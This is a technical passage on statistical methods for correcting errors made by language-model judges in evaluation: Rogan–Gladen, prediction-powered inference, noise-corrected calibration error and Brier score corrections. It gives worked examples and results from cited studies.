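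The table repeats the calculation for two worse judges. One has the error rates from Lee and colleagues' simulation, and the other is close to the typical judge of code feedback. True accuracy is 0.45 throughout.

| Judge | J | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.20, b = 0.02 | 0.78 | ±0.098 | ±0.088 | ±0.072 | ±0.065 |
| a = 0.30, b = 0.10 | 0.60 | ±0.098 | ±0.139 | ±0.092 | ±0.080 |
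| a = 0.75, b = 0.04 | 0.21 | ±0.098 | ±0.341 | ±0.105 | ±0.094 |

With the second judge, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than ignoring the judge. With the third, ordinary PPI is also less precise than ignoring the judge. PPI++ avoids this by giving a poor judge little weight, although estimating λ from a small audit adds some error that the formula does not include.

### Why researchers disagree about the method

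Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard estimator using the same data has a smaller variance than PPI++. In their simulations with a = b = 0.4, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. Two judges predicted the votes in three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons, and a random 10% of the votes served as the audit. The 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. A win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, so Rogan–Gladen's intervals were almost uninformative. The judges predicted the votes poorly, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

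Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because the audited answers may differ from the ones being scored. Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may collect them once and reuse them as new answers arrive. The share of correct answers can then change even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

Suppose the lenient judge grades a new batch of answers whose true accuracy is 0.70, but the audit comes from older answers with an accuracy of 0.45. The judge accepts 74.6% of the new batch. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct value, (0.746 − 0.20)/0.78 = 0.70. PPI subtracts the old average error of 0.101 and gives 0.645. The average error on the new batch is only 0.046, because it contains fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept. PPI++ with λ = 0.71 gives 0.59, which is worse because it relies more on the old human labels.

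PPI's estimate is J × (true accuracy) + (1 − J) × (accuracy in the audit). When Lee and colleagues held the true accuracy at 0.5 and varied the audit's accuracy from 0.25 to 0.75, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased.

The two groups analyse different situations. Chen and colleagues assume that the audit is a random sample of the answers being scored, and leave changes in the mix of answers to future work. If the evaluator can draw such a sample, PPI++ is the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the audit has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the answers being scored, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both.

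### A correction in practice

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper made the same criticism. Comparing reviewers of 82 papers produced 65,704 pairs of criticisms, too many to label by hand, so GPT-5.4 judged whether each pair was similar.

The researchers labelled 164 pairs themselves. The judge correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 96.8%). J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was therefore 0.84. After correction for the judge's errors, an estimated 5.1% of pairs with one human and one AI reviewer were similar, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 9.0%.

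The interval comes from a cluster bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. Each resample drew whole papers at random, because pairs from the same paper are not independent. The procedure also allowed for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

The interval is wide despite the large number of judged pairs because the estimated false acceptance rate, 3.2%, comes from only three mistakes in 94 pairs. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The corrected figure implies that the judge marked about 7.5% of the judged pairs as similar. At a false acceptance rate of 3.2%, mistakes account for about 3 of those 7.5 percentage points, but at a rate of 7.5% they could account for all of them.

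PPI would have been a poor choice with this audit. About 43% of the audited pairs were similar, so the judge missed more matches than it falsely reported and understated the share of similar pairs by 3.7 points. PPI would have added those 3.7 points to 7.5%, giving about 11%, twice the Rogan–Gladen figure. Weighting the audited pairs by their chances of selection would solve this problem if those chances were known.

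### Error rates borrowed from another model

If a and b depend only on whether an answer is correct, an evaluator can measure them on one model's answers and reuse them in the Rogan–Gladen correction for every other model, instead of labeling answers from each one. Fiedler tested this on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, using its answer key as the trusted labels.

Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. A third of the questions served as the audit set.

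On the biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, mainly because it rejected about 1% of Qwen's correct answers and 25% of Gemma's. The table shows each method's estimate of the two models' accuracy.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 | |
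| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, each model's own audit | 0.807 | 0.658 | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Gemma was more accurate, but the judge scored Qwen higher. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates widened Qwen's apparent lead. When two models share the same rates, a cancels out and the corrected difference is the measured difference divided by J, which here is −0.127/0.38, or about −0.33. Dividing by a positive J cannot change the sign, so this correction could not have revealed that the judge ranked the models in the wrong order.

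Using each model's own rates removed the false certainty but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, but its interval also did not contain the true difference. Because J is so low, PPI++ relies mostly on the audit labels, and Gemma's lead was probably larger on the audited questions by chance.

The set-up may have made J unusually low. A model can choose the right letter after incomplete or faulty reasoning, which the judge was instructed to reject. If Gemma did this more often than Qwen, part of the difference in false rejections came from the judging task. A judge that compares a final answer with a reference would not have this problem, though its error rates could still differ between models for other reasons, such as answer length or wording.

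The size of the error is easy to calculate. If an evaluator corrects a model's accuracy with borrowed rates a′ and b′ when the right ones are a and b, the bias is

[(1 − m)(a − a′) − m(b − b′)]/J′

where J′ = 1 − a′ − b′. For Gemma, the difference in false rejection rates alone lowers the corrected accuracy by 0.766 × 0.242/0.383, or 48 percentage points.

Borrowed error rates can mislead even when J looks similar for both models. On the mathematics questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's, and the interval for the difference included zero. The two models' true accuracies were almost equal, at 0.738 and 0.735, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6.

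Fiedler therefore recommends that researchers comparing models also report the difference in J between them, with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share rates, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. The check also requires labelled answers from both models, which removes much of the saving from sharing rates.

A judge can accurately measure the difference between two models while being wrong about the accuracy of each. On law questions, Mistral Large estimated the two models' accuracies at 72% and 70%, when the true values were 33% and 31%. The measured difference was almost exactly right only because the judge was equally lenient with both.

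### Setting limits on the error rates

The evaluator can also combine the data by maximum likelihood, choosing the values of m, a and b that make the observed audit and judge verdicts most probable. In large samples this is as precise as PPI++. With a small audit, however, it can produce implausible error rates because they match the judge's verdicts on the unaudited answers.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts a and b to ranges taken from the audit, which narrow as the audit grows. Each range is a 75% credible interval, meaning it has a 75% probability of containing the rate, given the audit and no prior preference for any value. In the worked case, 11 false acceptances among 55 wrong answers would restrict a to about 15–27%, and one false rejection among 45 correct answers would restrict b to about 1–8%.

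The limits reduce the variance but can introduce bias if the true rates lie outside them. The analysis covers the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes a and b at single values. If those values are slightly wrong, the bias stays the same as the data grow while the reduction in variance shrinks, so the method helps most with small audits. When most answers are correct, errors in the value chosen for b matter most.

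Shen and colleagues tested the method by estimating the error rate of a toxic-comment classifier and the share of a chatbot's responses that were unsafe. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the improvement that 10% more labels would give. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced mean squared error by up to about 23% on the first task and 30% on the second.

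The ranges come from the same labels that the likelihood uses, and the mathematical analysis does not cover using them twice. An evaluator could instead base the limits on outside knowledge of the judge, but Fiedler's results are a reason to be cautious about limits measured on another model.

### When the judge adds little

Every method here needs human labels, so the evaluator should check whether adding the judge improves on an estimate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the Rogan–Gladen estimate does so, assuming a = b and an unlimited number of judged answers. The judge must be right more than 85% of the time if true accuracy is 50%, and about 93% of the time if true accuracy is 10%.

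PPI++ has a lower threshold, but its gain still depends on r². In the worked case, r² is 0.61, and PPI++ makes the 100 human labels as informative as about 224. For the judge with a J of 0.21, r² is 0.08, and the 100 labels become as informative as about 108.

The Chatbot Arena test probably fell at the low end. The 41 to 49 human votes in each audit would have given 90% intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide on their own. The PPI++ intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

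*"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) compares such methods with using human labels alone on two public benchmarks. One measures how often people prefer a model's responses, and the other tests whether evaluators can identify the correct response in a pair. The evaluators returned numerical scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and some used a scale unrelated to the 0-to-1 labels.

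With 100 human labels, ordinary PPI on the raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.495 on the preference benchmark, compared with 0.0014 for the labels alone. These correspond to typical errors of 0.70 and 0.04 in a quantity between 0 and 1. Yes-or-no verdicts can't cause errors this large, because they are on the same scale as the labels.

Rescaling the scores with a straight line fitted to the human labels, which is nearly equivalent to PPI++, removed the problem. But it reduced the mean squared error of the human labels by only 2.4% on the preference benchmark and 9.8% on the correctness benchmark. With 400 labels, the reductions were 2.6% and 10.5%.

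*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) found even less benefit. Workers had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations from 1 to 9, with 7 or more counting as acceptable. On 4,501 of these ratings, the workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while 33 judge configurations accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%.

Lyu and Thompson then treated most of the workers' ratings as unknown and used the judges to help estimate the average rating and the share of acceptable responses. Using the judges did not reduce the typical error compared with using the known ratings alone (the median ratio of the errors was 1.00), and it widened the intervals at every number of known ratings they tried. In a version with a tuned weight, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.02.

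Much larger gains were impossible with these judges. Even after rescaling, the best judge's scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, which limits the reduction in typical error to about 4.3%. Each response had only one rating, so part of the unexplained variation may be disagreement between workers that no judge could predict.

A judge that compares short answers with a reference should do much better than this. Still, Lyu and Thompson cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Evaluators of the strongest models may have no judge clearly more accurate than the model, except where a reference answer makes judging easier than answering.

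## Correcting calibration error itself

Correcting a model's overall accuracy isn't enough to correct its ECE, because ECE depends on the accuracy in each bin. When a judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 grades the perfectly calibrated model whose answers fell into four equal bins, measured overall accuracy is 0.66 instead of 0.60, and measured ECE is 0.09 instead of zero. Subtracting the extra 0.06 from every bin corrects overall accuracy but lowers ECE only to 0.08. The judge overstates accuracy by 0.18 at confidence 0.3 and understates it by 0.06 at confidence 0.9, so subtracting the same amount from both bins can't correct both.

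The evaluator can't recover the missing information from the verdicts alone. Hanada and Futami give an example in which confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the annotator accepts a share 0.35 + 0.3c of the answers at confidence c. If a and b are both 0.2, true accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5c and ECE is 0.125. If both are 0.1, true accuracy is 0.3125 + 0.375c and ECE is 0.156. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs a and b from another source, usually an audit.

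### Noise-corrected ECE

Hanada and Futami's noise-corrected ECE (NC-ECE) undoes the judge's errors in each bin before comparing accuracy with confidence. It has four steps:

1. Replace each verdict (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected) with a corrected mark, (verdict − a)/J.
2. Average the corrected marks in each bin to estimate its true accuracy.
3. Subtract the bin's average confidence.
4. Add up the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

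With the lenient judge from the four-bin example (a = 0.20, b = 0.02, J = 0.78), an accepted answer gets a mark of 0.80/0.78 = 1.026 and a rejected one gets −0.20/0.78 = −0.256. These marks are not probabilities, but they have the right average for both correct and wrong answers. The judge accepts 98% of correct answers, so their average mark is 0.98 × 1.026 − 0.02 × 0.256 = 1. It accepts 20% of wrong answers, so their average mark is 0.20 × 1.026 − 0.80 × 0.256 = 0.

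The table shows the four bins after correction, first with the right value of a and then with an estimate that is too low.

| Confidence | Judge's acceptance rate | Corrected, a = 0.20 | Corrected, a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.395 | 0.25 | 0.295 |
| 0.5 | 0.512 | 0.40 | 0.436 |
| 0.7 | 0.590 | 0.50 | 0.530 |
| 0.9 | 0.707 | 0.65 | 0.671 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

With the right rates, the correction recovers every bin's accuracy and the true ECE of 0.15. Setting *a* to 0.15 gives an ECE of about 0.12, so the correction removes only about a third of the judge's error. Setting *a* to 0.25 gives an ECE of 0.19. Mistakes of this size are ordinary, since the standard error of *a* is 0.054 in an audit with 55 wrong answers.

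An evaluator with several judges can correct each judge's verdicts with that judge's own error rates and average the results, giving noisier judges less weight. This works even if the judges share mistakes, provided the error rates are right. The judges' errors need to be independent only when the evaluator estimates those rates from agreement between the judges.

NC-ECE assumes that a and b are the same at every confidence level. If they vary, it fails in the same way as any other correction that uses pooled rates.

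### Three sources of error

Hanada and Futami prove a limit on how far NC-ECE can be from the true ECE. For one judge, with probability at least 1 − η, the error is no larger than the sum of three terms:

- **Binning:** L × h, where h is the width of the widest bin and L is the fastest rate at which the gap between accuracy and confidence changes as confidence changes.
- **Sampling:** √(2(M ln 2 + ln(2/η))/n)/J, where M is the number of bins and n is the number of judged answers.
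- **Error rates:** the larger of the mistakes in a and b, divided by J.

J in these formulas is the estimated value.

Binning causes error because gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel within a bin when they run in opposite directions. Suppose a model states 25% confidence on half its answers and 75% on the rest, and half of each group is correct. Its ECE is 0.25, but the estimate is zero if all the answers go in one bin.

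Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but leave fewer answers in each bin. At the bin width that best balances the two effects, the combined binning and sampling error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. For four bins, 1,000 answers, a J of 0.78 and η of 0.05, the sampling term is 0.146. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the typical error is much smaller.

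Grading more answers does not reduce the third term. In the example with a at 0.15, this term allows an error of up to 0.05/0.83 = 0.06, and the actual error was 0.03. An evaluator can't turn the bound into a confidence interval because it depends on the true values of a and b, which are unknown.

### Tests with simulated and human annotators

Hanada and Futami first tested NC-ECE on simulated data that met all its assumptions. Three annotators labelled every example, and the researchers estimated the annotators' error rates from those labels, without using the true ones. With 8,000 examples, the average error in ECE was about 0.004 for two miscalibrated models, whose true ECEs were 0.090 and 0.083. For a perfectly calibrated model, it was 0.013. These results used all the examples both to estimate the error rates and to compute ECE. Reserving half of the examples for estimating the error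 rates made the results less accurate.

The next test was the recalibration experiment described earlier. Fitting classifiers' probabilities to the average noisy label usually made calibration worse, but fitting them to the corrected marks usually made it better. The data were income, credit, mortgage and medical records, and the simulated annotators had error rates from 2% to 30%. The table gives ECE against the original labels, averaged over all the conditions. This average was 0.080 before any adjustment.

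| Method | Fitted to noisy labels | Fitted to corrected marks |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.148 | 0.063 |
| Platt map | 0.120 | 0.025 |
| Fixed bins | 0.101 | 0.014 |

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. The fixed-bin method replaces each probability with the average mark in its bin, so it can follow any pattern of miscalibration. The correction did not help everywhere; on the medical records, temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.107 to 0.121 even with corrected marks.

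The third test used real human mistakes from CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 photographs, each with an original label and labels from three other people. Hanada and Futami reduced the labels to "animal" or "vehicle" and used an image model, CLIP, to estimate the probability that each photograph showed an animal. They then recalibrated CLIP with the fixed-bin method and measured ECE in three ways on separate photographs.

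| | Average human label | NC-ECE | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Fitted to raw annotations | 0.005 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Fitted to corrected marks | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Fitting to the raw annotations doubled the calibration error against the original labels, even though it made calibration look better. NC-ECE was close to the error against the original labels in every row, without using them. This is encouraging because the annotators' mistakes depended on the photograph and may not have met the method's assumptions.

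The annotators in these experiments were people or simulations, so the results don't directly show that NC-ECE would work as well with language-model judges. It might not, because the tasks had fixed sets of labels instead of free-text answers, and because a language-model judge may share the graded model's most confident mistakes.

### An earlier method for medical images

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes a similar correction that Penso and colleagues had developed earlier for medical images. The classifier chooses one of k classes, and a share ε of the labels have been replaced at random with other classes. A wrong prediction then matches the label with probability a = ε/(k − 1), and a correct one fails to match with probability b = ε. With nine classes and ε = 0.20, a is 0.025 and b is 0.20, almost the same as for the strict judge in the four-bin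 example.

The method uses an adaptive ECE, which puts equal numbers of examples in each bin. It corrects each bin's accuracy with the straight-line formula and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Penso then chose the temperature that minimized this corrected error. The table gives the adaptive ECE, measured against true labels, for a ResNet-50 network when 20% of the labels used for recalibration were wrong.

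| Dataset | Not recalibrated | Noisy labels | Noisy labels, corrected | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.046 | 0.118 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| HAM10000 | 0.035 | 0.188 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| PathMNIST | 0.115 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.022 |

Across three networks and three datasets, temperature scaling on noisy labels made calibration worse in eight of nine cases. The wrong labels lowered measured accuracy, so the networks looked overconfident and temperature scaling reduced their confidence too much. A strict judge would have the same effect.

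Those results used the true value of ε. When Penso estimated the error rates from the noisy labels, the correction sometimes made the results worse. More than 60% of the images in ChestX-ray14 belong to a single class, "no finding", and the estimation method did not work well on such unbalanced data. With 5% of the labels wrong, adaptive ECE was 0.128 with the correction and 0.059 without it.

### Auditing every bin

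An evaluator can avoid assuming that the judge's error rates are the same in every bin by auditing a random sample of answers from each bin and applying prediction-powered inference to each bin separately. The estimate of a bin's accuracy is then the judge's acceptance rate on the unaudited answers minus its mean error on the audited ones.

Suppose the lenient judge grades 250 answers in each of the four bins, and annotators label another 25 from each bin. The table uses the judge's expected acceptance rates and a plausible set of audit results.

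| Confidence | Acceptance rate | False acceptances | False rejections | Mean error | Corrected accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.395 | 4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.235 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.512 | 3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.392 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.590 | 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.550 | 0.150 |
| 0.9 | 0.707 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.627 | 0.273 |

The corrected ECE is 0.149, close to the true 0.15. The same procedure would work for the judge that accepts 35% of wrong answers in the top bin and 5% elsewhere. In that bin, its error would average 0.11, exactly the amount by which it overstates accuracy. The correction with pooled rates removed only 0.01.

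The main weakness is that each bin has few labels. With the variance formula from Chen and colleagues, the standard error in the top bin is about 0.06, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.25 but not one of 0.05. In the bottom bin, the standard error is 0.08, which is larger than the true gap of 0.05. Estimating the top bin's accuracy to within 0.05 would take more than 120 labels, even with unlimited judged answers.

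Adding the judge's verdicts to the 25 human labels reduces the standard error by a third in the top bin, from 0.095, but by less than a tenth in the bottom bin, from 0.087. Weighting the verdicts, as in PPI++, can prevent a poor judge from adding noise, but 25 labels are too few to choose a good weight for each bin. Chen and colleagues show that any weight chosen without looking at the labels leaves the estimate unbiased, so an evaluator could use one from an earlier audit.

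When the audit finds no mistakes in a bin, the estimated correction and its estimated standard error are both zero, which wrongly suggests that the judge is perfect. With 25 audited answers and no mistakes, the judge could still be wrong on up to about 11% of the bin.

If the error rates are constant, pooling the same 100 labels to estimate a and b gives a more precise accuracy estimate for each bin. The standard error in the top bin falls from 0.063 to 0.047. But an error in the estimate of a shifts all the bins in the same direction, while errors in separate audits partly cancel. The model in the example is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE is average confidence minus overall accuracy. Separate audits are the better choice for ECE here even when the rates are constant, because they give a standard error of 0.037, compared with 0.045 for pooled rates. Pooled rates are more useful for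 a reliability diagram, once a test has found no sign that the errors depend on confidence.

### Why noise raises ECE

ECE is still biased after the bins are corrected. In a bin whose true gap is zero, chance makes the estimated gap positive about as often as negative, but taking the absolute value counts both as miscalibration. If the estimated gap has a standard error of s, its absolute value averages about 0.8s. A perfectly calibrated model audited as in the last example would have an average corrected ECE of about 0.05.

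Dividing by J increases this upward bias because it magnifies the noise in the verdicts. Suppose a bin holds 100 answers and the judge accepts about half of them. The acceptance rate has a standard error of 0.05, so if the true gap were zero, chance alone would produce an absolute gap of 0.04 on average. Dividing by a J of 0.78 would raise that to 0.05, and dividing by 0.21, the J of a typical judge of code feedback, would raise it to 0.19. Hanada and Futami prove that when a and b are known, the bias is at most √(M/n)/J. The bias also explains why the errors in their simulations were largest for the perfectly calibrated model.

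The bias is a problem even with perfect labels. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured it in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) by simulating image classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of examples gave less biased results than bins of equal width, because most confidences were high, which left some equal-width bins nearly empty.

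Roelofs and colleagues also tested how often each method detected miscalibration at a 5% false-alarm rate. With fewer than 500 examples, the calibration error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. These results are for root-mean-square calibration error, measured with correct labels. To get the same precision after correcting for errors in a judge's verdicts, an evaluator would need more data, roughly in proportion to 1/J², even if a and b were known.

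Two methods in the study reduce the bias. One estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. The other, proposed by Roelofs and colleagues, starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. Subtraction did better for perfectly calibrated models, and the second method did better for realistic, miscalibrated ones. The choice of measure also affected which recalibration method was selected. For ten networks, the researchers compared the selection under each measure with the selection under their best estimate of the true error. The selections matched three times with standard ECE and seven times with the new measure.

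*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows how to reduce the bias in ordinary ECE. The evaluator simulates many sets of bin accuracies around the observed ones, calculates how much the noise raises ECE on average, and subtracts that amount. For the audited bins above, which have standard errors of 0.06 to 0.08, this lowers ECE from 0.149 to about 0.143. The adjustment is small because most of the gaps are large compared with the noise. The paper calls the method a heuristic, and the method removes only part of the bias when the true error is close to zero.

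### Correcting the Brier score

The Brier score is easier to correct because it averages squared errors directly, without bins or absolute gaps. As shown earlier, a false acceptance at confidence c changes an answer's squared error by 1 − 2c, and a false rejection changes it by 2c − 1. If v is the judge's verdict and y the true mark, both changes equal (v − y)(1 − 2c). The evaluator averages this quantity over a random audit and subtracts it from the Brier score on the judged answers:

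corrected Brier score = judged Brier score − average of (v − y)(1 − 2c)

The result is unbiased even if the judge's errors depend on confidence. If the audit samples some answers more heavily than others, the average needs the same inverse-probability weights as any other audit estimate.

In the 100-answer audit above, each false acceptance at confidence 0.3 adds 0.4, each one at 0.7 subtracts 0.4, and each one at 0.9 subtracts 0.8. The false rejection at 0.7 adds 0.4. Errors at 0.5 have no effect. These effects sum to 4 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, or −0.004 per answer. Subtracting −0.004 from the judged score of 0.249 gives 0.253; the true score is 0.255.

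However, the correction has a standard error of about 0.015, more than twice the bias of 0.006 it is meant to remove. With this judge and only 100 labels, the uncorrected score would usually be closer to the truth. The correction is more useful when the judge is lenient mainly at high confidence. In the example where the judge accepts 35% of the wrong answers in the top bin, the bias is 0.020, slightly larger than the standard error.

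An evaluator who knows a and b, and has good reason to think they are constant, can correct each answer's score without auditing the answers being scored. Liu and Chen give the formula in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*. If an answer's squared error would be S₁ when correct and S₀ when wrong, its corrected score is

- [(1 − a)S₁ − b·S₀]/J if the judge accepts it
- [(1 − b)S₀ − a·S₁]/J if the judge rejects it

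At confidence 0.9, S₁ is 0.01 and S₀ is 0.81. With the lenient judge, an accepted answer scores −0.011 and a rejected one scores 1.015. A squared error can't be negative or greater than 1, but the scores in the top bin average 0.290, exactly the true value. Liu and Chen prove that the expected score is correct whenever the rates are correct, and that its variance grows as J falls.

### Reporting intervals

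A bootstrap can provide confidence intervals for the corrected estimates. Fiedler recommends resampling the audited answers and the judged answers separately, because both contribute uncertainty. For calibration error, the evaluator would repeat the calculation on each resample, including the estimates of a and b or the mean error in each bin. If the audit drew a fixed number of answers from each bin, the resampling should do the same. When several answers come from the same question, the evaluator should resample whole questions.

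Bootstrap resamples tend to give higher ECE values than the original sample, because each resample adds new noise to the bins and the absolute value turns some of that noise into extra calibration error. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports bootstrap intervals for a smoothed version of ECE and warns that they may not contain the estimate itself. A simple bootstrap interval also can't include zero if every resampled ECE is positive, so it can't show whether a model is perfectly calibrated.

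For squared calibration error, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an interval that doesn't require resampling. The method starts from an estimate with the upward bias removed and adjusts the interval's limits when the error is close to zero. In large samples, the interval contains the true value at the stated rate. The method assumes the labels are correct, so an evaluator using it with corrected verdicts would also have to account for uncertainty in a and b.

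The difference between average confidence and corrected overall accuracy is useful to report alongside ECE. Positive and negative gaps can cancel out in this difference, but noise does not push it upward, and an ordinary confidence interval works for it. In the audited example, the difference is 0.15, with a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.22, so the model is clearly overconfident on average. A reliability diagram with an interval for each bin shows where the model is overconfident. At confidence 0.9, the interval for the gap is 0.15 to 0.40. At confidence 0.3, it is about −0.09 to 0.22, so the audit can't establish whether the model is overconfident there.

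## When to require a human or a mechanical check

A judge is good enough if its mistakes are too small to change the conclusion. The bias formula gives the largest error rates an evaluator can accept, and an audit shows whether the judge stays below them. If the judge doesn't, or the audit is too small to tell, the evaluator needs labels from people or a program.

### Setting a tolerance

In a bin with true accuracy m, false acceptances raise measured accuracy by a(1 − m) and false rejections lower it by b·m. To keep each effect within a tolerance t, the evaluator needs

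a ≤ t/(1 − m) and b ≤ t/m

The table gives the limits for a tolerance of 0.02.

| True accuracy of the bin | Highest acceptable a | Highest acceptable b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 2.2% |

The two effects have opposite signs, so a judge within both limits changes the bin's accuracy by at most 0.02. If this holds in every bin, ECE and the Brier score also change by at most 0.02. AUROC can change much more. When only 1% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts 2% of wrong answers and makes no other mistakes lowers an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.62, even if its errors are unrelated to confidence.

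When comparing two models, the evaluator should set the tolerance for judge error in each score below half the smallest difference that matters, because the judge may raise one model's score and lower the other's.

The upper end of the audited interval, not just the estimate, has to meet the limit. Suppose a judge accepts 3 of 112 wrong answers in a bin with a true accuracy of 0.6. The estimate of a, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, is 2.7%. That is under the limit of 5%, but the 95% interval extends to 7.6%. At the same observed rate, the audit would need about 350 wrong answers to bring the upper end below 5%.

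A judge that accepts no wrong answers would pass after being tested on 73 of them in a bin with an accuracy of 0.6, or 169 in a bin with an accuracy of 0.1. Finding that many wrong answers takes a little under 190 labels in either bin. If the bin holds fewer answers than that, having people label them all is simpler.

These limits apply to uncorrected verdicts. An evaluator who corrects the verdicts with an audit should compare the tolerance with the corrected estimate's margin of error instead.

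### Conditions that rule out judge-only grading

A judge whose J is near zero can't be used alone for grading. Correction can't help, because Rogan–Gladen divides by J and PPI++ gives such a judge's verdicts almost no weight. In Fiedler's biology test, the interval for one judge's J on Gemma's answers ran from −0.06 to 0.25. Because this interval includes zero, the judge's verdicts on those answers may carry no information about correctness.

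Using only a judge to grade answers is also unsafe when the judge's error rate varies with the model's confidence or differs between the models being compared. If the judge is lenient toward high-confidence answers, it can hide overconfidence.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how much a judge's error rate varies with the agent it judges. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, an agent writes a patch for a reported issue, and unit tests check whether the patch works. Three judges saw the issue and the patch for 250 of the tasks, but not the unit tests. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed patches, depending on which of 35 agents wrote them. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95%.

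The judges were most lenient with the strongest agents. Among agents compared on the same tasks, the rank correlation between success rate and false acceptance rate averaged 0.82. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of a different agent program.

Li then compared 20 pairs of successive agent versions. The judges' estimates of the change in success rate were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old version increased the average error to 19.5 points, because the rates had changed and J was low. In one case, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4, but two judges' scores showed clear improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

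A judge can also reverse the ranking of two models. On retail tasks from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but it was 17.8 points higher when GPT-6 Sol judged the conversations. The written policy forbids an agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, and when GPT-6 Sol rejected conversations in which Claude had succeeded, it cited this rule about a third of the time.

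A third condition is that the judge has no reference on questions it can't answer. Krumdick and colleagues found agreement close to chance in this situation. An example from Kumar and colleagues shows why a better judge may not help. A user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and a system with three retrieved passages replied that they did not give enough information. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it found a price range in one of them and flagged the reply. The judge may not need the whole source. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the text still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text.

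Finally, a human or mechanical check is needed when the difference of interest may be smaller than the judge's possible bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that agrees with the truth on a share r of answers can misstate a model's accuracy by as much as 1 − r in either direction. If r is all the evaluator knows, the ranking of two models is certain only when their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 95% agreement, they must differ by more than 10 percentage points. To rank two models that differ by two points, agreement must exceed 99% on both.

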